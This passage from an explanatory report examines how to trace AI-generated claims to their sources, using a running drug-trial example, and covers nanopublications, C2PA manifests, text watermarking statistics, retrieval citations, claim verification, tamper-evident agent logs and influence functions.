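| Assertion | Comparison 1 | tested | the drug against a placebo |
| Assertion | Comparison 1 | measured | deaths |
| Assertion | Comparison 1 | found a reduction of | 30% |
| Provenance | The assertion | derived from | 10.1234/trial |
| Provenance | The assertion | generated by | run 7 |
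| Provenance | Run 7 | associated with | the research assistant |
| Provenance | The research assistant | acted on behalf of | the developer |
| Publication information | This nanopublication | created by | the developer |
| Publication information | This nanopublication | created on | 2 March 2026 |

The provenance relations come from PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. PROV distinguishes entities, activities and agents. The trial paper and the assertion are entities. Run 7, in which the assistant searched and wrote, is an activity. The assistant and the developer are agents because they bear some responsibility for what happened. PROV has separate categories for software, people and organisations, so the table can name the model without making it an author, and can also name the company responsible for it.

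PROV also distinguishes between using a source and deriving something from it. If run 7 retrieved three trials, it used all three, but the sentence about deaths may derive from only one. Software cannot infer derivation from use, so someone has to assert it, as with Xanadu's links for paraphrases.

Nanopublications would solve Xanadu's problem with paraphrase. Once the journal retracts the trial, anyone could search for all assertions derived from 10.1234/trial, whatever words the assistant had used. The publisher of a nanopublication can withdraw it by publishing another that retracts it. Many nanopublications have a hash of their content in their identifier, so nobody can alter one undetected while keeping the same identifier.

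The main drawback is the work of writing claims in this form. The table leaves out the dose, the patients and the length of the trial, which a doctor would need, and adding them would make it several times longer. Two people may also encode the same claim with different relations, so a search for one misses the other. A language model could do the encoding with little human effort, but someone would then have to check that it didn't turn "may reduce deaths" into "reduced deaths".

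### Page anchors and the answer "no evidence"

In *Traceable Scholarship*, Jing (2026) proposes a less demanding record for humanities research. It leaves claims in ordinary prose and links them to pages. When software converts a scanned book into text, it inserts a marker called a page anchor at each page. Each anchor records both the page's position in the file and its printed number, because page 192 of a PDF may be page 170 of the book. The anchors stay with the text when the software splits it into chunks for retrieval, so the AI system can cite a page that the reader can open.

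Jing wants the evidence required to depend on the type of claim. A claim about what Kant wrote needs a page number. An interpretation of several texts needs the passages behind it and an account of the reasoning, and a claim about how scholars ought to work needs arguments. The system should find its evidence before it writes. Otherwise it may produce a fluent explanation and leave the researcher to find citations to attach afterwards, which Jing calls "hallucination laundering". If it finds too little evidence, it should answer NO_EVIDENCE instead of relying on the model's training.

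Jing tried the approach on a claim by the philosopher Zhang Rulun that Kant's universalism is not really universal, particularly in how it treats non-European peoples. The software had split a 29-volume edition of Kant into 12,891 chunks. An AI agent searched them in five rounds, and essays were then compared closely by hand.

The first two rounds, which used Chinese queries, returned almost nothing but lectures on anthropology. In the third, the agent searched for German titles and terms and found Kant's mature essays, including a definition of race on printed page 100 of volume 8 and an essay on universal history from page 20 of that volume. In the fifth, it looked for Kant's views on Chinese and Indian philosophy and found only scattered remarks in lectures. Jing concluded that the tension between Kant's universalism and his racial classification is real, but that the evidence does not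 support the stronger claim that he systematically disparaged non-Western philosophy.

The saved searches are the most useful part of the case because they expose an error that page numbers could not. If the agent had stopped after two rounds, it would have missed the most important essays, even if every page it cited was correct. For the same reason, NO_EVIDENCE can only mean that a particular search found nothing. Jing words the message that way, and the system separately records which files it was allowed to search, but a reader would also need to see the queries.

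The case is weak evidence that the approach works in general, because it covers one question, and Jing helped build the system, set the task and judged the result. Jing also reports that researchers returned to the original documents more often when they had page anchors, but gives no counts. The feature that makes the system refuse to answer without evidence was only partly built. A planned evaluation would use three collections of documents with ten questions each, including two about something the documents do not mention. Those six questions are too few to estimate how often the system would invent an answer.

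### AI answers in a world of registered papers

Standards bodies have not settled how AI systems should pass on this information. In NISO's view, most current efforts concern how AI companies gather content, such as rules on what they may crawl, and do little to preserve provenance afterwards. C2PA tracks content from creator to consumer, but Carpenter argues that generative AI breaks this chain of custody. He wants provenance built into the tools themselves. NISO planned quick pilot projects in mid-2026 instead of forming a dedicated working group, and aimed to have something for the community to consider by the autumn.

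Whatever format emerges, existing registries link registered objects to each other, and an AI answer is not usually registered. The research assistant may cite 10.1234/trial correctly, but nobody deposits its reference list, so the answer does not appear among the works that cite the trial. Page anchors do not help, because they lead only from the answer to the source.

A developer could register an assistant's answers, since things published outside journals, such as the Leiden Declaration, can have DOIs. But a popular assistant probably writes more answers in a day than the 32 million articles in Crossref's 2017 count, and many of them are private. Registering only the reports that people publish or base decisions on would be more realistic. The journal could then find the assistant's report, but it would find the briefing only if the colleague registered that too and listed the report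 or the trial among the briefing's references.

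## The case for watermarking text and signing files

Two-way links and registries depend on publishers to deposit their reference lists and on readers to keep the citation when they paste a sentence. An origin mark requires nothing from either group. The AI developer adds it as the output leaves the model, so one software change marks every answer. Companies already use this approach on a large scale. Anthropic and Microsoft both mark AI-written text in their products, largely in response to EU law.

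Developers can attach a signed record to a file. The record holds plenty of detail but is easy to separate from the content. Developers can also watermark text through the model's choice of words. This watermark holds almost no detail, but anyone who copies enough of the text copies the watermark too.

### How software signs a file

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit hosted by the Linux Foundation. C2PA calls the record a manifest, or a Content Credential when addressing the public.

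Suppose the research assistant saves its report on the drug as a PDF. Under the version of the standard that C2PA (2026) published in January, the assistant's software first writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One records when the assistant created the PDF and that a trained model generated the content. Another, the hard binding, contains a hash of the file. The manifest will sit inside the PDF and cannot contain a hash of itself, so the software skips the bytes reserved for the manifest when calculating the hash.

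The software then puts a hash of each assertion into a list. C2PA calls this list a "claim", but the term doesn't refer to factual claims such as the one about deaths. Finally, the software signs the list with the developer's private key.

These steps make it hard to alter anything unnoticed. If someone changes a word in the PDF, the file no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If they change that hash too, the assertion no longer matches the list, and if they change the list, the signature check fails. They could still delete the whole manifest or sign a new one with their own key, but the new manifest would not carry the developer's signature.

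The C2PA standard also separates information the signer vouches for from information it only passes on. If a user enters her name as the report's author, the software should list it among the "gathered" assertions, which are not attributed to the signer.

### Certificates and the trust list

An overseer who checks the signature needs to know that the public key belongs to the developer. A certificate authority verifies the developer's identity and signs a certificate linking that identity to the key. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that they have reached the right website.

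Anyone can set up a certificate authority, so C2PA keeps a list of those it trusts. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), checking software can give one of two results for an intact manifest. The manifest is "trusted" if the signer's certificate traces back to the list, and "valid" if nobody has tampered with it but the signer may not be on the list. A fraudster with a home-made certificate could therefore produce a valid manifest, which might reassure a reader who did not know the difference.

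Products can also go through a conformance programme, in which C2PA assesses whether they follow the standard and meet its security requirements. The programme began in June 2025, and 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026. Other products may follow the standard, but buyers have to rely on the vendor's claim that they do.

A manifest normally stops being valid when its certificate expires. To prevent this, the software can obtain a signed statement from an independent time-stamping authority that the signature existed at a certain time. In the drug example, the time-stamp would also show that the assistant wrote its report before the journal retracted the trial, which matters when judging whether the assistant made a mistake.

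As with any signature, a manifest can pass verification even if its assertions are false, such as a false statement that a person wrote the report. In its answers to common criticisms, C2PA (2025) accepts this limit and says its credentials complement fact-checking. It also defends its use of certificates, which PDF signatures have relied on for decades.

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, security researchers Golaszewski and colleagues (2026) call C2PA promising but argue that people should not yet rely on it for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. Investigating who is responsible for a false medical claim would probably also be a high-stakes use.

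### Following an edited file back to its source

Files change after someone signs them, so C2PA lists earlier files as ingredients of later ones. A parent ingredient is the file someone edited to make the current one. A component is a file placed inside it, and an input is something that helped produce it, such as the prompt given to a model.

Suppose the journal also published a signed chart of the trial's deaths. The colleague crops the chart in an image editor and then puts it in her briefing, using software that supports C2PA for both steps. The image editor creates a manifest that records the crop and lists the journal's chart as the parent. The briefing's manifest then lists the cropped chart as a component. At each step, the software copies the older manifests into the new file, so an overseer who has only the briefing can trace the chart back to the journal, even offline.

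This is a real source trail, and neither the journal nor the colleague has to do extra work to keep it. But it leads only from the briefing back to its sources, so the journal's editors cannot use it to find the briefing after the retraction.

The trail also breaks if someone edits the chart in software that ignores C2PA. A later program can start a new manifest, but it has to list the chart as an ingredient of unknown provenance. People can also remove information deliberately. For example, a photographer may want to keep a secret location out of later versions of a picture, and C2PA allows this as long as the new manifest records that information was removed.

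If a file loses its manifest, a soft binding may help recover the manifest. The software stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and connects it to the content with a watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a value calculated from what the file shows or plays, such as the pixels of an image. Someone with a screenshot of the chart can calculate its fingerprint and search the repository for a close match.

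An ordinary hash would fail here because a screenshot has different bytes from the original. The fingerprint tolerates small differences, so it can still match the screenshot, but it can also match the wrong image and cannot prove that the right one is unaltered. C2PA therefore requires the hash in every standard manifest and makes soft bindings, such as fingerprints, optional.

### Documents and plain text

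C2PA began with media such as photographs but now covers most documents. Rosenthol of Adobe announced that version 1.4, from November 2023, added e-books and Office files. Version 2.3, from January 2026, added plain text. The current version is 2.4.

A manifest can also describe only part of a document. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) gives the example of a PDF whose manifest records that an AI writing assistant generated paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section. This is much more useful to an overseer than a label on the whole document, though a paragraph may still contain a dozen claims.

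Plain text is harder because it consists only of characters, with no separate place for metadata. Encypher, a company that helped write the text part of the standard and sells related services, describes three solutions in *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. A web page can hold the manifest, or a link to it, in its header, and source code can hold it in a comment. For other text, software can write the manifest in invisible characters.

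The invisible characters are the 256 "variation selectors" in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. They normally choose between forms of the preceding character, such as a coloured and a black-and-white emoji. A byte also has 256 possible values, so the software can encode each byte of the manifest as one selector and add the resulting string to the end of the text.

If the colleague had copied the assistant's whole answer into an email, the manifest would have come with it. But she copied only one sentence, so the manifest's invisible characters stayed at the end of the original. Even if she had copied the last sentence with the manifest, the check would have failed because the hash covers the whole answer.

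In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the scheme uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules for them. They concede that it is unlikely to interfere with searching or displaying text, the usual problems with invisible characters. The standard itself allows invisible characters only where no other method is feasible, according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for another implementation.

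### A pattern in the choice of words

A text watermark puts the record in the wording itself. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a model that has written "The weather today was cold and". The next word is likely to be "overcast" or "grey", and normally a random number decides between them. A watermark uses a secret key to influence thousands of such choices, leaving a pattern that readers cannot see but someone with the key can detect.

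*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that is easy to analyse. Models choose tokens, but the method is easier to follow with words. Before each choice, the software combines the key with the preceding word to seed a random number generator, then uses the generator to pick a favoured set of words. This set contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, usually written γ (gamma). The software adds a bonus to the model's score for every favoured word and lets the model choose as usual.

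If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "grey" is in the favoured set, a bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of "grey" by about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. After a different word, the generator would pick a different set, and "overcast" might get the bonus instead. A reader therefore won't notice a consistent preference for either word.

To test a text, the detector uses the key to work out the favoured set at each position and counts how many words fall into it. The detector does not need the model. If a text has *T* words, of which *g* are in their favoured sets, the test statistic is:

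z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In a text without the watermark, each word has probability γ of being in the favoured set, so the expected count is γT. The numerator is the excess over that count and the denominator is the count's standard deviation, so *z* measures how surprising the excess is.

If a watermark favours half the vocabulary for each word, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, *z* is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than 2 in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

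This is strong evidence about one suspicious text but weaker evidence when someone searches a huge collection. A detector that flagged every text with a *z* above 4 would wrongly flag about 30 in every million human-written texts. The formula also assumes the words are independent. A text that repeats one phrase 20 times could score highly because of a single coincidence, so a careful detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

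### Why short and factual texts carry little signal

In the example, 65% of the words were in the favoured set. A 20-word passage with the same share would have 13 favoured words and a *z* of only 1.3, and about one in eight unmarked passages of that length would have at least 13. If the share stays constant, *z* grows with the square root of the length, so a text needs to be four times as long to double its score.

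"The drug cut deaths by 30%" has six words. Even if all six were in the favoured set, *z* would be only 2.4, and one in 64 unmarked sentences of that length would score as high by chance. That evidence is too weak to justify attributing the sentence to an AI system. The EU's code of practice takes account of this and does not require watermarks on free-form text of fewer than 200 tokens, according to Search Engine Journal.

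Factual text is also harder to watermark because there is often only one plausible next word. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached the word "Principia", so the next word has to be "Mathematica", whether or not it is in the favoured set. A bonus of 2 makes little difference when the alternatives have almost no chance.

If 120 of the 200 words in a factual text are forced in this way, about 60 of them will be in the favoured set by chance. If 65% of the other 80 are favoured, the total is 112 and *z* falls from 4.2 to 1.7, a score that about one in 20 unmarked texts would reach. A quotation is the extreme case, because the model has to reproduce every word. The watermark is therefore weakest in the exact figures and quoted findings that an overseer most wants to trace.

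### How SynthID-Text differs

Adding a bonus to some words slightly changes how the model writes. Suppose the model would choose one word 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. With a bonus of 2 and half the vocabulary favoured, the first word's share falls to about 83%, averaged over many contexts, because the rarer word gains more when it is favoured than the common word does.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this by holding a tournament between possible words. The model first draws several candidates according to its usual probabilities, and the same word can appear more than once. With two rounds, it might draw "grey", "overcast", "overcast" and "cloudy". The key and the preceding words then give each word a score of 0 or 1 for each round:

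| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 1 | 0 |
| overcast | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 1 | 1 |

In the first round, "grey" beats one "overcast" and "cloudy" beats the other. In the second, "cloudy" beats "grey", so the model writes "cloudy". If two words have the same score, the software picks one at random. The real system uses many more rounds and calculates their combined effect without drawing every candidate.

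The detector averages the scores of the words in a text. The average should be about one half for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text, because high-scoring words tend to win the tournament. If the next word has to be "Mathematica", all the candidates are "Mathematica" and the tournament cannot raise the score. SynthID-Text therefore has the same difficulty with factual text.

The tournament preserves the model's word probabilities on average. Suppose again that one word has a 90% probability, and that the tournament has one round and two candidates. Both candidates are the common word 81% of the time, and they differ 18% of the time. When they differ, each word is equally likely to score higher, so each wins half of those tournaments. The common word therefore wins 81% plus 9% of the time, which is its original 90%.

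Google also tested the watermark on part of the traffic to its Gemini assistant and found no statistically significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a controlled study, raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that a developer can watermark all its text without annoying users, which removes one of the main reasons not to do it.

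### What Anthropic marks

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026 supports the text watermark, and the company has been adding it to older models. By early December, its list had 19 marked models. The watermark applies worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Claude also attaches C2PA manifests to file types that support them, such as PNG and JPEG.

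For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. This fits how such watermarks work, because at the lowest "temperature", for example, a model always picks the most likely word, which leaves no random choice for the key to influence.

The free tool *Check if a file was made with Claude* lets anyone check a file for Claude's credential, but it does not check text. Anthropic limits watermark detection to a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and for some businesses that have to verify their own output. It plans to widen access, but for now a newspaper editor could apply to test the briefing and an ordinary reader could not.

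Anthropic says the detector estimates how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing a text at some point. It cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If Claude corrects only the commas in a human's essay, the changes will probably be too sparse to detect. But if Claude translates the essay, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a watermark even though all the ideas are the human's.

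A negative result is even weaker evidence. The text may be too short, an unmarked model may have written it, or someone may have paraphrased it. Another company's model would have its own key and perhaps a different method, so an overseer with an anonymous text may have to ask each developer to check it. Some developers may have no text watermark to check for. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that OpenAI's watermarking focused mainly on images and audio.

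The watermark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. This protects users' privacy, but an overseer who detects the mark cannot use it to find the session's log. Chan and colleagues had considered hiding an instance's ID in its text, which would have made that possible. For the same reason, Claude's watermark could not act as a soft binding that leads back to a particular manifest.

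### Microsoft's layers for Office documents

Many people would write a briefing like the colleague's in Word, perhaps with help from Microsoft's assistant Copilot. Microsoft (2026) marks AI-generated text in Office in three ways:

| Mark | What it covers | If people edit the document |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest | Files that the Copilot app creates | It may disappear |
| Office provenance marker | Files that people create or edit with Copilot's help | It remains |
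| Text watermark | Text that the underlying model writes | It may disappear if people rewrite the text |

The manifest is difficult to use with Office documents because its hard binding suits finished files. Several people may edit a Word document at once, and each change alters the hash. Microsoft says the current standard does not yet support this kind of editing.

The Office marker is an identifier in the file's metadata. It survives editing because it does not depend on the content, but for the same reason it shows only that AI helped to create or edit something in the file, which could be the whole briefing or a single heading. Converting the file to another format may remove the marker. To identify AI-written text more precisely, the overseer would need the watermark and the model provider's detector.

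### What the marks show about the drug trial

Suppose the research assistant runs on Claude and its developer signs the PDF report. An overseer who has only a few hundred words pasted into an email cannot check the signature, but the watermark may still show that Claude was probably involved. She then knows to check the citations carefully and which company to ask about them. She could not learn this from links or registries if the text arrived with no citation or signature.

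Now suppose the assistant wrote that the drug cut deaths "by up to 30%", and the colleague pasted a whole page but deleted "up to". Because the watermark tolerates small edits, it would survive this one without revealing it, and the detector would still link the page to Claude, including a stronger claim than Claude made. The hard binding would expose a change to the PDF, but it doesn't cover the pasted page, so the overseer would have to compare the page with the signed original to find the deletion.

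Neither mark leads to the trial, and both would pass their checks just as well if Claude had invented it.

### Listing sources as ingredients

C2PA lets software record sources by listing anything it gives to a model as an "input ingredient". C2PA's white paper shows how to do this for prompts, reference images and settings such as the random seed. The record can also refer to the data used to train the model, with a hash for each folder.

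In principle, the research assistant could list the trial paper in the same way, with a hash of the version the model received. If the publisher had signed the paper, the assistant's software could include the publisher's manifest too. C2PA also lets an ingredient point to a region of a file, so the assistant could identify the table with the death rates.

Anthropic says the credential on Claude's files shows only that Claude was involved in producing them. Microsoft says its C2PA credential records that AI generated the file. An overseer who opened either credential would still need the citation in the text to find the trial.

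A list of inputs would also not trace each claim to its source. As with PROV, a record of the papers the assistant used does not show which one the sentence about deaths derives from. C2PA does not require software to link an input to a specific part of the output. The developer would have to add those links, and its software would need to track them while the model was writing for them to be accurate.

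## The case for recording sources while the answer is produced

While the research assistant is writing its answer, its software can record exactly which papers it has retrieved and which passages it has given the model. Anyone who sees only the finished answer has to infer the sources, as Forethought's proposed tool would, and may pick the wrong trial. Supporters of recording during generation therefore want developers to save the list of papers and passages while it is still available. According to Creative Commons, most current systems were not designed to preserve this information.

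The records developers can save depend on how the system produces its answers. Software that retrieves documents can attach a passage to each sentence, and an agent that works for hours can log every step. A model that answers from memory retrieves nothing, so any search for its sources has to start with its training data.

### Attaching a passage to a sentence

A retrieval system first splits each document into passages, often a few sentences long. When a user asks a question, the system ranks the passages by how closely their words or meaning match it and gives the model the best matches. The model then cites passages by their identifiers, as Claude does.

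Splitting a document into passages can mislead the model before it writes anything. Suppose one passage ends with the sentence about deaths, and the next begins "This effect appeared only in patients over 75". If the software retrieves only the first passage, the assistant will probably overstate the result, even though it cites the passage correctly.

Models can also misquote. Anthropic's Citations feature for Claude avoids this by copying the quoted text directly from the source into the answer. Creative Commons contrasts this with Pleias's small open models, which write the quotations themselves. These models can quote any stretch of text, not only a ready-made passage, but the system cannot fully guarantee that their quotations match the source.

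*Attributable by Construction* (2026) adds a check to this more flexible approach. The model writes a claim and copies a quotation that supports it. Ordinary software, rather than the model, then searches the document for the quotation and records where it starts and ends, because models miscount positions. In the drug example, the record would tie the assistant's sentence to characters 12,001 to 12,040 of the trial paper. If the software finds no close match, it drops the claim. This loses some true claims but should block invented quotations.

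Xanadu could not link a paraphrase to its source unless someone asserted the connection. When a model cites sources as it writes, the model supplies that connection, and it may pick a genuine quotation that does not support the claim. Developers therefore often use a second model to check whether the claim follows from the quoted passage.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) uses a different check, which repeats the original question but gives the model only the cited passage. If the answer changes, the passage was not enough to produce it. Roughly half of the passages that models named as their sources failed. The test is most useful for private documents, because a model that can already produce a famous result without the passage could give the same answer whatever passage it received.

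A passage can pass all these checks without having shaped the answer. A more direct test is to remove the passage and have the model answer again, but a long report could need hundreds of reruns. Creative Commons describes a method that takes less computation, ContextCite, which includes or leaves out random subsets of the sources and uses the results to predict how much each source affects the answer.

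### Splitting an answer into claims

A single citation may cover several claims. Suppose the assistant writes "The drug cut deaths by 30% and caused no serious side effects" and cites the trial. If the trial did not report side effects, the second claim has no source, but a reader would not know that from the citation.

*ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a system that checks each claim separately. A model splits the answer into the smallest claims that make sense alone, and a second step compares them with the original sentence. For each claim, the software searches the stored evidence for names and keywords from the question and answer, ranks the results, and judges whether the evidence supports the claim. Claims with numbers go through a stricter check of value, unit and scale, which should catch a claim of 30% when the source gives 30 deaths. If the system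 flags a claim as unsupported, a specialised model reviews it.

Saxena and colleagues tested the system on two tasks:

| | Financial advice | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 840 | 723 |
| Claims checked | 23,093 | 3,082 |
| Supporting source in the top five results | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Claims judged supported | 87.4% | 69.6% |
| Average time per run | 85 seconds | 161 seconds |

In the financial task, eight agents gathered market information and recommended investments. The evidence came from the agents' own logs, so this task depended on recording during generation. A claim judged "supported" could therefore still be false. If an agent fetched the wrong share price, a claim that repeated the price would pass.

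For the Wikipedia questions, Saxena and colleagues count the unsupported 30.4% as hallucinations. This seems too harsh because the search found no supporting source in 27.3% of cases, so many of the flagged claims may be true statements that the search failed to match. A language model judged the claims, and nobody compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers or tested the system against a rival. The tests are good evidence that software can check thousands of claims individually, but not that its verdicts are correct.

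A system that checks only the claims in an answer will also miss what the answer left out. *PaperTrail* (2026) also splits the source papers into claims and matches them with the claims in the answer. A reader could then see that the trial limited its result to patients over 75 and that the assistant did not mention this.

### Computing a number from its data

A number in a sentence can have a stronger link to its source than a citation provides. Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents*, replace such numbers with formulas. They use Fluid, a programming language that tracks which data each result depends on. The writer selects a phrase, and a model writes a formula to produce it from a table. The software runs the formula and compares the result with the phrase, and the writer approves or rejects the formula. A reader who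 hovers over the phrase sees the table cells behind it.

Suppose 200 of the 2,000 patients on placebo died, and 140 of the 2,000 on the drug. The assistant's report would contain a formula that calculates 1 − 140/200 from the table's cells and displays 30%. If the journal corrected 140 to 194 and the report loaded the new table, the figure in the sentence would change to 3%. Neither Crossref nor Xanadu could connect the correction to this sentence. But Fluid would do nothing about a retraction that left the table unchanged.

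The same method works for some words. An author can make "better" or "growing" depend on a comparison between two cells, so a change in the data can reverse the wording.

Piscitelli and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o, now an old model. GPT-4o wrote a correct formula 74.9% of the time when it was given the phrase to produce, and 57.1% when it was not. It succeeded on 97% of phrases about the highest or lowest value but only 20% of those that required calculating a difference, so a percentage fall in deaths would probably have been hard.

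A formula can also give the right answer by luck. In one test, the model fetched a figure from the wrong row, and the researchers noticed only when they changed the data and reran the formula. Of 300 test runs, 121 had at least one such error, although 42 of those eventually succeeded. Newer models should do better, but an author who checks only that the sentence says "30%" would still miss these errors.

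### What an agent's log should contain

An agent may search for papers, take notes and delegate work to other agents before it writes a sentence. A citation records only the end of this process. To reconstruct the rest, an overseer needs a run log, which records the requests the system received, the material it retrieved, the tools it called and the text it wrote during the task.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each action. For one of the research assistant's searches, they might contain:

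| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposes a search for trials of the drug |
| Policy evaluation | A rule that permits searches of medical journals allows it |
| Human approval | None required |
| Execution | The exact query that the software sent |
| Effects | The search returned three trials |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the documents that the assistant had already retrieved |
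| Code provenance | Hashes of the assistant's software and its search tool |
| Delegation provenance | The lead agent that requested the search |

The overseer can use the hashes to tell whether her copy of a paper is the version the assistant used. She can read the assistant's copy only if the developer kept it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning. They argue that it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Leaving it out is reasonable for their main cases, such as finding out who approved a command that deleted a company's database.

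It is less suitable for tracing a claim. An agent might summarise the trial in its notes on Monday and write the report from those notes on Tuesday, without the paper in its input. If the notes changed "may reduce deaths" to "reduced deaths", an overseer would need the notes to find the error. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes how agents paraphrase evidence, compress it into memory and pass it to other agents before using it in a claim. It concludes that reliable claim-level provenance for long runs is still an open problem.

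For scientific work that AI systems steer, *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) proposes also recording the model's version, its exact input and settings, any confidence estimate, and the rule that turned its output into an action.

### Making deletions visible

If a developer deleted an embarrassing entry from a log, a hash chain would expose the deletion, because the next entry would still contain the missing entry's hash. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing and replaying agent sessions, traces this technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

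The last entry in the chain has no successor, so deleting it leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 actions at ten positions. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed the final entry.

Their recorder therefore also builds a Merkle tree for every batch of 100 entries. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash, the root, remains. Any change to an entry changes the root. With these trees, the recorder detected every edit and deletion in the test.

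The tree also lets an overseer check one entry without reading the others. Suppose a batch has four entries, A, B, C and D. To prove that C is in the batch, the developer gives her C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. She calculates the root from these and compares it with the stored one. For a batch of 100 entries, she would need only seven hashes. This is useful when auditing a medical assistant, whose logs contain other users' private questions.

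But a developer who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain and the tree after deleting an entry. It could also keep one log for the regulator and another for a customer, each with hashes that match. To prevent this, the recorder publishes every root on a public blockchain, where the developer can't replace it. In the tests, the recorder detected conflicting versions of a log only after the researchers added this step, and it then detected all of them.

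Recording sources while the answer is produced takes little time and can be inexpensive. The recorder typically took about 48 millionths of a second per action. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the roots for 100,000 actions would cost $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network, but $6,885 on Ethereum's main one.

The public log does not have to be a blockchain. Certificate Transparency records websites' certificates in public logs that anyone can check and that operators can add to but not alter. These logs also use Merkle trees, which let an operator prove that today's log still contains yesterday's entries unchanged. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the idea to agents, cites a calculation that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that such a log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if the parties agree in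 advance on who runs it.

Chatbot conversations are harder to record because users can edit an earlier question or regenerate an answer, which creates a legitimate second branch. *VCT* (2026) gives each branch its own chain of hashes and records the deletion of a conversation as an event. An overseer could see that a user had regenerated the answer about the drug five times and kept the one with the largest effect.

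None of these methods reveals an action that the recorder never received. Zhao's remedy was a second record kept by another party. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead suggest passing all the agent's actions through hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. That would make the recorder harder to bypass, though not impossible. If the developer loses the log entries, a published root shows only that a log once existed.

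### Following a mistake through the log

A complete log of a long run may have thousands of entries, so an overseer also needs to know how they are connected. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard with categories for prompts, model calls, tool use and responses. A small piece of software around each model call saves the prompt, the response and the model's settings, then links them to the data the agent used and the decision that followed.

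Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. After each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several settings, and an AI agent chooses one for the next layer. Each choice informs later ones, so a bad one can spoil the layers that follow. Researchers can trace a faulty decision back to the prompt and the sensor readings, or forward to everything that depended on it. Souza and colleagues demonstrated these searches on an imitation of the printing process, which was still under development. They did not measure how often such searches find the real cause.

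The forward search would be useful when the journal retracts the drug trial. The assistant's developer could search its logs for the paper's hash and list every report whose run retrieved it. The list would include reports that paraphrased the trial or did not cite it, which Xanadu and Crossref would miss. It would also include reports that retrieved the trial but did not rely on it, so someone would have to separate the two kinds. It would not include the briefing, because the colleague pasted the sentence outside the system.

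### Estimating the influence of training text

If the assistant writes "30%" from memory instead of searching, the log contains only a question and an answer. The sources are somewhere in the training data, which the developer processed months earlier.

One way to find them would be to remove a document, train the model again, and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for billions of documents is impossible. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the formula, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017:

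influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- **θ** is the list of the trained model's parameters.
- **z** is one training example, such as a passage from the trial's abstract.
- **L(z, θ)** is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts z.
- **f(θ)** is whatever one wants to explain, such as the log-probability that the model writes "30%" after "The drug cut deaths by".
- **∇** means the gradient, a list of how much a quantity changes when each parameter increases slightly.
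- **ᵀ** turns the column of numbers in ∇f into a row, so that multiplying it by the rest gives a single number.
- **H** is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. It describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as each parameter changes, and **H⁻¹** is its inverse.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. Giving z more weight in training pushes the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on z, hence the minus sign. H⁻¹ converts this push into the distance the parameters would move before training settled again, and the gradient of f converts that movement into a change in the answer. With N training examples, removing z should change f by about −1/N times z's influence.

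A toy model with one parameter, θ, shows how this works. θ estimates the percentage fall in deaths, which is 10% in nine of the model's ten training documents and 30% in the other. The loss for each document is half the squared difference between θ and the document's figure, so training settles on the average, 12. If f is θ itself, ∇f and H are both 1, and ∇L for the 30% document is 12 − 30 = −18. Its influence is therefore +18, and removing it should change θ by −18/10, or −1.8. The true change is −2, because the other nine documents average 10. The predicted change is slightly off because the formula uses a linear approximation around the current model.

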